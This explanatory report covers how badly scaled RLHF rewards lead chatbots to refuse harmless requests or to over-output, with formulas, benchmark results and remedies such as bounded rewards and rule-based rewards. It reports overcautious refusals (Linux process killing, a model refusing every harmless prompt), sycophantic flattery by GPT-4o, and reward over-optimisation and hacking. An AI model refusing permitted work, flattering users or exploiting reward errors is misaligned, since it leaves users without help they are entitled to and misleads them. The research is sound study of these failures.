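# How badly scaled rewards make chatbots refuse too much or say too much

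## How rewards train a chatbot, and the two ways it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Human raters compare answers, and a second model learns from their comparisons to give any answer a score, called a reward. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answer that get high rewards. RLHF became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and most large chatbots since then have been trained with some form of it.

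A reward model may rank two answers correctly but still score them too far apart or too close together. A developer who adds several rewards together may also let one outweigh the rest. Mistakes like these can lead to two common complaints about chatbots, that they refuse harmless requests and that they say things they should have withheld. It is harder to say how often they do, because refusals also have causes outside the rewards.

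### The training recipe

Most accounts of RLHF start with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) still presents InstructGPT's three training steps as the standard method, but notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also uses rewards from automatic checkers.

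The first step is fine-tuning on example answers. A language model fresh from its initial training only continues text. When Lambert gives one the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies the name and then continues with scraps of unrelated web pages. OpenAI's contractors therefore wrote example answers, and training on about 13,000 prompts taught GPT-3 to imitate them. The next stage uses two copies of the fine-tuned model. One stays frozen as the reference model. The other, called the policy, is the chatbot in training. Mathematically, the policy is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

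Next come the comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a language model altered so that it takes a prompt and an answer and gives back a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

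The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. A difference of 0 means that raters would split evenly, 1 means that about 73% would choose A, 2 about 88%, and 4 about 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log P(winner beats loser). This loss is largest when the model scores the loser above the winner.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. Each difference represents the log-odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. Raters in their study agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, each rater would pick the favoured answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference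 of roughly 1.6. The difference reflects how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. It is therefore larger when raters all prefer the tidier of two layouts than when they split over a dangerous answer.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them without any human looking on, and an algorithm changes the policy so as to maximise the average of

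r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives that answer and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). It charges the policy for drifting, and the coefficient β sets the price. An answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference model does costs 2.3 times β.

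The penalty exists because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. If training optimises the reward hard enough, the reward keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) saw the beginning of this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the scores from the model used for training were higher than those from the independent one.

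### From a score to a change in the model

A reward of 3 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 1, but bad on one where it usually gets 5. The algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an answer did than expected, instead of the raw reward. According to Lambert, each update multiplies the advantage by the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make the answer more likely. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the change grows with the size of the advantage. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward and how they limit the size of each update.

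Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains another large model, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each point in the answer. Comparing the outcome with that prediction gives a separate advantage for each token (a word or piece of a word). PPO then takes several update steps on the same batch of answers. At each step, it computes the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy generated the batch. The objective clips this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage beyond 1.2 times its old value does not improve the objective further. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the policy, but it does not shrink the advantage itself.

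Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. It has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expected score. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a form of normalisation, which turns them into about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Scores of 20, 10, 10 and 0 would give the same normalised advantages. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, notes that developers mostly use PPO for RLHF and GRPO for rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct answer to a sum, though either algorithm can serve either purpose. According to Lambert, many developers now switch off the KL penalty when training on verifiable rewards.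 Only the clip, the step size and the length of the run then keep the policy near its starting point.

### Refusing too much and saying too much

Over-refusal means declining, or answering evasively, a request that the model should have answered. The best-known examples date from 2023. Lambert quotes an early chatbot's reply to a user who asked how to kill a Linux process ("kill" is the ordinary Unix command for stopping a program). The chatbot declined to give advice on harming "Linux processes or any other living being" and recommended reading the documentation. Later that year, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused a similar question about Python processes on a server. Such crude refusals have since become much rarer.

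The opposite failure is over-output, in which the model gives what it should have withheld. This report uses the term, which is not an established one, to cover problems that researchers mostly study under separate names, such as disallowed content (instructions for a weapon, for example), undeserved praise and confident guesses. Suppose a user asks about a plan to borrow against their house and put all the money into one share, and the chatbot calls the plan bold and well judged. No safety rule forbids that reply, but the praise is undeserved and the user may act on it. A documented case of the same tendency occurred in April 2025, after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user told the model that they felt they were both "god" and a "prophet", and Lambert quotes the reply, which began "That's incredibly powerful."

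Grouping these failures together hides differences between them, since a model can be strict about weapons and still flatter everyone. They are grouped because they involve the same kind of scoring error. An answer that should have scored below some alternative (a refusal, a criticism, an "I don't know") scored above it, or not far enough below.

### How researchers count the failures

To measure over-refusal, researchers need safe prompts that look dangerous. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 of these by hand, in ten types. One type uses words with a harmless second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and another puts violence in a safe setting such as a video game. They also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by changing as few words as possible in the safe ones, for example by replacing a Python process with a person in a question about killing it. They read every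 model reply and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, where the reply contains both a refusal and an answer.

| Model | Safe prompts refused (fully + partly) | Unsafe prompts refused (fully + partly) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
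| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |

The plain Mistral model did best of the five on the safe prompts, but it complied fully with 64% of the unsafe ones. Llama 2 with its original system prompt did best on the unsafe prompts and balked at well over half of the safe ones. Both scores are needed to judge a model. One that refused everything would be "perfectly harmless but also completely useless", as Röttger and colleagues put it, and one that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts. The table also shows how much a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation) can change both scores without retraining, so a refusal rate never reflects the rewards alone.

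XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) reported that Meta's Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts, and they built a larger benchmark, *OR-Bench*, in response. They had one language model write harmful requests and rewrite each into five borderline but harmless ones, then kept those that a majority of three other models classified as safe. The resulting 80,000 safe prompts include a hard subset of about 1,000. A separate set of 600 toxic prompts identifies models that answer anything.

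Across 32 models from 2023 and 2024, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Successive releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same tradeoff. The March 2023 version refused 57% of the hard safe prompts. The last version refused only 13%, but its refusal rate for toxic prompts had fallen to 62%. The tradeoff is not inevitable, since GPT-4 became much safer than that last GPT-3.5 release with about the same low rate of over-refusal. The correlation also comes from comparing models across eight families, so it does not show that increasing the safety reward in any one of them would raise both refusal rates.

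The absolute refusal rates also call for caution. Cui and colleagues filled the hard subset with prompts that at least three leading models had already refused, which raises the rates. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset but 73% of the full set. Even the full set consists of prompts designed to provoke refusals, and a random sample of ordinary prompts produces very few refusals. The paper also estimates that 1.8% of the prompts the panel passed as safe are toxic, based on a test against expert labels in which the panel passed 16% of the toxic prompts. The share may well be higher in the hard subset, since prompts that several models refuse are the most likely to deserve refusal.

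Neither benchmark tests for flattery or guessing, so a model could do well on every safe and unsafe prompt in both and still praise the plan to mortgage the house.

### Three meanings of "badly scaled"

People use the phrase for three different faults, which need different fixes. The Linux question illustrates all three, with plain instructions and a refusal as the two candidate replies.

*The whole reward is too large or too small.* If the reward model gives the instructions 2 and the refusal 1, multiplying every score by ten keeps the order the same but widens the gap from 1 to 10. The KL penalty stays the same, so the policy moves much further from the reference model on the same evidence. Dividing every score by ten makes the penalty dominate, which leaves the policy close to the habits it had after fine-tuning. The size of the reward matters only relative to β, the weight on the KL penalty,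 and its effect on the odds of refusing can be calculated exactly.

*One reward is too large beside another.* Developers often judge helpfulness and safety separately. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for the two and found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting choices on the other. Suppose a developer adds two such rewards, multiplying the safety reward by a weight w. The instructions get 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. The refusal gets 0 for helpfulness and, because this safety reward slightly favours any refusal, 1 for safety. At w = 1 the instructions lead by 2 to 1. At w = 3 the refusal leads by 3 to 2, although neither reward model has changed. If the weight is too low, a harmful answer to a request that really is dangerous can score higher than a refusal.

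*The gap between two kinds of answer is wrong.* Here the reward model gives the refusal 2 and the instructions 1. Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in the data Meta used to train Llama 2 for safety, but they could not check because the data are not public. A reward model trained on comparisons with that slant could easily learn to score refusals higher wherever the word appears. Multiplying its scores by any positive number still leaves the refusal with the higher score, so fixing the problem requires changing the comparisons or the reward model. The gap can also favor the right answer but be the wrong size, as when a refusal to help with a bomb beats the recipe by only a tenth of a point.

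In practice the faults overlap. Raising w from 1 to 3 changes the balance between safety and helpfulness, but it also makes the total reward larger relative to the KL penalty. An experiment that raises a safety weight and keeps β fixed therefore changes both.

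## What the size of a reward does to the odds of refusing

If a training run reaches its optimum, a short formula gives how far rewards of a given size move the chatbot from the reference model and what share of requests it then refuses.

### The refusal formula

Take one prompt x. Training searches for the probabilities π(y|x) that give the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence, with the one constraint that they add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution, which handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each answer's probability is zero:

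r(x, y) − β( log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β + c, where c is the same for every answer to the prompt. Exponentiating both sides gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β )

The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the total is 1. Now sort the answers into refusals and compliant replies, and suppose that all refusals earn one reward and all compliant replies another. Dividing one group's probability by the other's and taking logarithms gives

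log-odds of refusing = reference log-odds + (r_refuse − r_comply)/β

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmless question 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), and the reward model wrongly scores refusals higher.

| β | Refusal's lead in reward | Odds of refusing multiplied by | Refusals at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 12 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |

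Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so whether a β of 0.1 is strict or lax depends on the scale of the rewards.

If the reward scale is too small, the trained model can still comply with dangerous requests too often. Suppose the reference model gives a bomb recipe 20% of the time, and the refusal's reward is only 0.1 higher than the recipe's. At β = 0.1, the trained model still gives the recipe about 8% of the time. If the refusal's reward were 0.5 higher, that would fall to about 0.2%.

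Real refusals vary in score, so the formula uses the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's refusals, and the highest-scoring refusals dominate that average. If half the refusals tie with the compliant replies and the other half lead by 0.5, the average lead is 0.25, as in the first row of the table, but the refusal rate is about 89% instead of 58%. A single stock phrase that the reward model happens to score highly can therefore cause most of the increase in refusals.

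*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that errors in the reward pass through the same exponent. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.23 in the reward gap multiplies the odds by ten. Raising β reduces the effect of the error and of whatever the reward model got right by the same proportion.

### Why real runs differ from the formula

The formula describes the end point of training. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewrites the training objective as −β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the optimal one, plus a constant. Training therefore moves the policy towards the optimum, and a run that stops early falls short of it. With a very small β, training may never reach the optimum. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets β to 0.005 for most of its runs. At that value, a reward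 lead of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so the optimal policy would refuse a given prompt almost always or almost never. The length of the run then probably matters as much as β. Normalisation inside the optimiser can also change the effective scale of the reward.

Training runs can also end far from the optimum. In theory, lowering β never reduces the average reward, but *SuperHF* (2023), which compares RLHF with a method based on repeated supervised fine-tuning, reports RLHF runs where it did. The average score was −2.86 with no KL penalty, rose to −1.85 at β = 0.2 and fell to −2.13 at 0.4. The paper attributes the poor scores at low β to unstable training.

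In the same paper, a model trained by the supervised method with no KL penalty was asked "How does an ice cream machine dispense ice cream?" It replied that the conversation could not continue because the content violated "our community standards". It gave the same or a similar reply to nearly every hostile test prompt and to some ordinary ones. The paper reports no refusal rate for harmless prompts, so the example shows only that such a failure can happen. The failure does fit the formula, in which the highest-scoring answer takes over as β approaches zero, however small its lead. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar prediction for rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. A network that cannot reproduce the optimal mixture of good answers may settle on one of them and repeat it.

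### Agreement is not importance

The size of the gap comes from the raters, by way of the Bradley-Terry formula. If 99% of them prefer the refusal, the gap is log(99/1), or about 4.6. If 60% do, it is log(60/40), or about 0.4. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the reference odds of refusing by the raters' own odds, which are 99 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by the raters' odds raised to the tenth power. A 60–40 split in favour of refusing then takes a model from 10% refusals to about 87%. Four raters in ten wanted an answer, and about one user in seven gets one. (This assumes that the reward model has learned the split accurately and that the developer has not rescaled its scores.)

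A small β thus makes the model almost always follow even a slight majority of raters. And because the reward gap measures how much raters agree, not how much the choice matters, an easy verdict can outweigh a more important contested one. Suppose one user asks for a stranger's home address, and 99% of raters prefer a refusal. Another user, caring for a sick relative, asks how much paracetamol in a day is dangerous, and 60% of raters prefer an answer. Getting the second verdict wrong could be fatal, but its gap is less than a tenth the size of the first one's.

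The two reward gaps affect each other because one network answers both requests, and what it learns from one prompt carries over to others. In the extreme case, where the network had to use a single refusal rate for both, training would follow the average gap, which favours refusing by about 2.1. It would take more than eleven requests like the carer's to balance one like the request for an address. Real networks can tell these two requests apart, so the effect is weaker, but it should still favour refusing wherever a harmless prompt resembles one on which raters found it easy to choose refusal.

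Raters often agree more about important differences, because they are more likely to notice a serious error than a slight one, but comparisons alone cannot establish how closely agreement tracks importance. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no algorithm using only such comparisons can reliably find the model people would most prefer. Their example is the choice between correcting a factual error on one prompt and improving the style on another. They collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a better answer, and models trained with this information did better on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. It is not known whether this information would also reduce needless refusals.

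Comparisons also don't fix the zero point of the scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) notes that each prompt can have a different offset. Scores of 5 on one question and 2 on another therefore don't show which answer is better. These offsets cancel in the refusal formula, but they matter for some of the remedies below.

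### Over-optimisation

A large reward relative to β also lets the policy move further from the reference model, into answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to carefully measure the resulting harm. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used one of InstructGPT's reward models, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human labellers and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, and optimised a policy against these proxies while tracking the gold reward.

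The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

R = d(a − b log d)

for reinforcement learning, and d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit after the fact.

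Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed the same curve whatever the KL penalty, depending only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. If the result holds more widely, the scale of the reward mainly determines where on the curve a run stops, and a developer who monitors quality during training can compensate for a badly chosen scale.

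The curve tracks average quality, and how quality declines depends on what the proxy gets wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on a reward for harmlessness alone. As the model moved away from its starting point, its replies to different questions became more alike. At a KL divergence of about 14, the dominant pattern was advice to talk to a therapist, doctor, lawyer or other professional. Such a reply is an evasive form of over-refusal when the model could have safely answered the question. This is the most direct evidence of over-refusal in these experiments, although Wang and colleagues counted the replies by searching for the names of professions, which also catches sensible advice.

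*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far a policy should move from its starting point, given the number of comparisons, M, used to train its reward model. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. A KL divergence above about log M risks over-optimisation, and a smaller one wastes information.

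The gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, only through its logarithm, so adding data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, only doubles log M. Their measurements clearly ruled out gains proportional to M or √M. With the smallest reward model, though, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the slow growth is better established than the exact law. They did not train a policy either, but picked or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of samples, in one version with the exp(r/β) formula itself. They again used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people.

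### When a few rewards are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL divergence, so far a fair measure of how much a policy has changed, can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They split the reward into true quality plus an error and asked how often the error takes extreme values. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero.

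Suppose the reference model's chance of earning a reward above t is 1/t³, a heavy tail, and a new policy differs only in raising this chance to 1/t. Rewards above t then add at least about 1 to the policy's average reward. The KL divergence is only about 0.013 when t is 1,000, and about 0.00003 when t is a million. A policy can gain any amount of average reward this way with almost no KL penalty. If the reference model's chance is e^(−t) instead, a light tail, raising it to 1/t gives a KL divergence of about 1 however large t is, because the reference model produces such answers much more rarely. The refusal formula also fails in the heavy-tailed case, since the average of exp(r/β) is infinite and no optimum exists.

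A chatbot trained this way would behave almost exactly like the reference model, including where that model refuses too much or says too much, but would occasionally produce something bizarre that got a huge reward. A developer watching the average reward and the KL divergence would think the run had gone very well.

There is little evidence that this happens with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with an open reward model called Starling, and the rewards looked roughly normal, hence light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward at a KL divergence of more than 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so rarer ones with more extreme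 scores may exist.

Light tails alone do not make a reward safe. Kwa and colleagues proved that optimisation improves true quality under light tails, but only if the error is independent of quality. True quality fell in Gao's curves even though reward models appear to be light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. A failure of independence fits over-refusal better than a rare extreme score does. If the reward model overrates cautious phrasing, its errors are modest and all point the same way, and the policy can gain reward from them on thousands of prompts.

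For heavy-tailed rewards, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalizes making very rare answers common more heavily. The paper proves that a fixed divergence then limits how large the reward can get, provided that the tails are not too heavy. The guarantee covers only the reward model's score, not the quality of the answers.

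### Putting a bound on the reward

A more direct remedy is to change the reward before using it in training. The simplest version is a ceiling, min(r, c), which lowers every score above c to c. Fu and colleagues tried several ceilings with Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and found that lower ceilings reduced over-optimisation. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the proxy reward but increasing wins against the starting model.

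A ceiling removes the differences in reward between answers that score at or above it. If the ceiling is 1, an excellent answer worth 3 and an adequate refusal worth 1 get the same reward, so the model chooses between them as the reference model did. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that a plain cap reduced the exploitation of reward errors but sometimes left the model worse than one trained on the unshaped reward.

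Smooth curves avoid the sudden tie. Wang and colleagues propose the log-sigmoid-centred transform (LSC):

u = log σ( r − r_ref )

Here σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the reward of an acceptable reference answer to the same prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a rater would prefer the new answer to the reference. Fu and colleagues use this probability as the reward and call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). The table shows the reward for five answers of increasing quality.

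| Chance of beating the reference answer | Raw reward, r − r_ref | LSC | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −9.21 | −9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.61 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 4.60 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | −0.001 | 0.999 |

The last two rows are Wang and colleagues' example. Both answers are clearly good, and a learned reward model is unlikely to tell them apart reliably. But at β = 1 the raw reward multiplies the odds in favour of the second answer by 10, while LSC multiplies them by 1.01.

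For harmlessness, the reference answer was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". A more cautious reply that beats it 95% of the time leads by 2.9 on the raw scale but by only 0.64 under LSC, so the model gains much less from adding caution. A harmful reply that beats the refusal 1% of the time still trails it by 3.9 under LSC, so most of the penalty for being dangerous remains.

Wang and colleagues trained PaLM 2 with PPO on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons released by Bai and colleagues. Models trained on the transformed reward won more often than models trained on the raw reward at every KL divergence, and they referred users to professionals far less often. Two language models judged the responses, and one of them had been trained on the same comparisons as the reward. Centring the reward without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because the offsets cancel.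 Using the log-sigmoid with one fixed reference value for all prompts did worse than the raw reward, because a fixed value is too high for some prompts and too low for others.

PAR keeps every reward between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues compared it with other methods on Gemma2-2B after one pass through about 33,000 examples. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each trained model's answers against those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are corrected for answer length, and 50% means no improvement.

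| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

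These figures exaggerate the raw reward's disadvantage because they come from the end of the run, after the model trained on it had collapsed. A developer would have kept an earlier version. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version in a run and mainly lengthens the period in which training can safely stop. It helped Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which collapsed without it, but made little difference to Qwen3-4B. The effect was also smaller under GRPO. Two of the researchers judged 200 answers by hand and preferred the PAR model's answer about 70% of the time, close to the automatic judge's figure. None of the tests measured refusals of harmless or dangerous requests.

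Part of PAR's advantage may come from scale alone. The logistic function is never steeper than 1/4, so PAR shrinks every gap between rewards at least fourfold. At a fixed β, this has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. A fair comparison would give the raw reward a β at least four times as large. Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since standardising the rewards did not prevent the collapse.

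PAR also compresses differences between very low rewards, which matters for over-output. In the first two rows of the earlier table, an answer that almost every rater would reject and one that even more would reject differ by 4.6 on the raw scale but by 0.01 under PAR. If the first is a rude reply and the second a working recipe for nerve gas, training discourages them about equally. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the general point with a trading program, which has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one if its reward is bounded. LSC keeps the difference, but its reward has no lower limit.

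Bounding a reward doesn't change which answer scores higher. Suppose the reward model scores a refusal one point higher than the instructions for killing a Linux process, and the reference model refuses 10% of the time. At β = 0.1, training on the raw reward raises the refusal rate to more than 99.9%. PAR, with the instructions as the reference answer, cuts the gap to 0.23 and the refusal rate to about 53%. Dividing every reward by a little over four would have the same effect. The chatbot still refuses five times as often as before training, because the reward model scores the wrong answer higher.

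## How preference data give refusals the wrong score

A reward model can learn to overrate refusals if they win far more often than they lose in its training data, even if no rater ever preferred a needless one. The more often refusals win, the larger the reward gap that fits the Bradley-Terry formula. If they win every time, widening the gap always reduces the loss, so the score for refusals climbs until training stops. Whether that high score carries over to harmless prompts depends largely on how many comparisons refusals lose in the data.

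### Raters who picked the worse reply

Anthropic ran into an early version of this problem when Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the reward model was trained to score lower. Each conversation continued from the reply the worker picked, so conversations tended to improve in the helpfulness task and get worse in the harmlessness task.

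The harmlessness data therefore contained many bad replies to dangerous requests and few very good ones. A very good reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". Their reward model had little chance to learn that such a reply is better than "I can't answer that", so the flat refusal scored near the top. Refusing was also easy to learn, because the policy only had to recognise a sensitive request, while being helpful takes a different answer every time.

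Many of the models trained at this stage gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues compared the reward model's scores for one policy's replies with its scores for the replies in the comparison data. On the harmlessness prompts, the policy scored at the upper end of the range, where the reward model had few training examples. On the helpfulness prompts, its scores were well inside the range. The researchers concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

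The KL penalty cannot have done much to prevent this, because its coefficient was only 0.001. Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have left the penalty out.

Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This gave helpfulness more influence on the updates but did not change the reward model's scores, and traces of the old behaviour remained in the later models. They also planned to collect harmlessness data in which workers choose the best reply. In early trials, some workers found it confusing to provoke harm and pick the least harmful reply at the same time. Bai and colleagues had not yet tested their explanation by training on this kind of data.

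### The chatbot that refused everything

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a clearer case at OpenAI. The annotators had detailed guidelines and had been labelling similar prompts for months. For each prompt, they sampled four replies, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal reply. If the request called for a refusal, a short and polite one scored 7, a long-winded one scored lower, and a reply with disallowed content scored 1. The researchers turned these ratings into comparisons and added them to a much larger set about helpfulness alone, so that safety comparisons made up about 1% of the total.

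The first chatbot trained on this reward refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. It also got a perfect score for safety.

Mu and colleagues traced the failure to their instructions, which asked annotators for diverse replies but did not specify how many harmless prompts should include a refusal as an example of a bad reply. Only a third did, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one in the safety data. The helpfulness data contained no unsafe requests, so the reward model probably learned to score refusals mostly from the safety data, which made up only 1% of its training data. On harmless prompts, its average score for refusals was almost as high as for helpful answers.

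A near tie does not fully explain a refusal rate of 100%, because the refusal formula leaves the odds unchanged when two kinds of answer get the same reward. Mu and colleagues say only that the near tie made the reward easier to exploit. A few refusals may have scored higher than most helpful answers despite the similar averages, and those refusals would dominate the formula's result. A refusal also gets its score reliably, while the policy's own attempts at a helpful answer may be worse than the samples in the plot. The policy was also learning to refuse dangerous prompts at the same time, and that behavior could easily spread to harmless ones.

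The researchers repaired the data by replacing one non-ideal reply to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. The chatbot trained on the corrected comparisons no longer refused everything, which no rescaling of the original reward could have achieved. In the later evaluations, it answered about 85% of harmless prompts.

### Scoring answers by rules

Even the corrected model refused 15% of harmless prompts, and every change to the policy on refusals would have required collecting more comparisons. Mu and colleagues therefore proposed writing the policy directly into the reward. Their example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns each request one of three responses. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for users who talk about harming themselves, also acknowledges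 their distress. All other requests should get a full answer.

Mu and colleagues broke the policy into 21 true-or-false statements, which they call propositions. Examples are that the reply contains an apology, that it criticises the user's morals, and that it contains disallowed content. Another language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a reply. The researchers had noticed that language models are more accurate when judging narrow questions like these than when rating a whole reply against a long policy. They labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions. On these replies, the largest grader was right about 94% of the time, and the smallest about 44%.

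Rules then sort replies into five classes, from ideal to disallowed, according to which propositions hold. For a dangerous request, an apology and a refusal are required and a lecture makes the reply unacceptable. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is the probability of a proposition or a class, and each w is a weight. The three response types have separate weights, about 20 each.

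To choose the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a dangerous request these could be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply with the disallowed content. For every pair in which the rules rank reply a above reply b, the fitting procedure charges a hinge loss:

max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

The loss is zero once the better reply scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a bomb recipe 3 and a refusal 1. The rules then have to favour the refusal by 3 points to bring the loss to zero. If the helpfulness model already scores a good answer to a harmless question 2 points above a refusal, the loss is zero without the rules adding anything.

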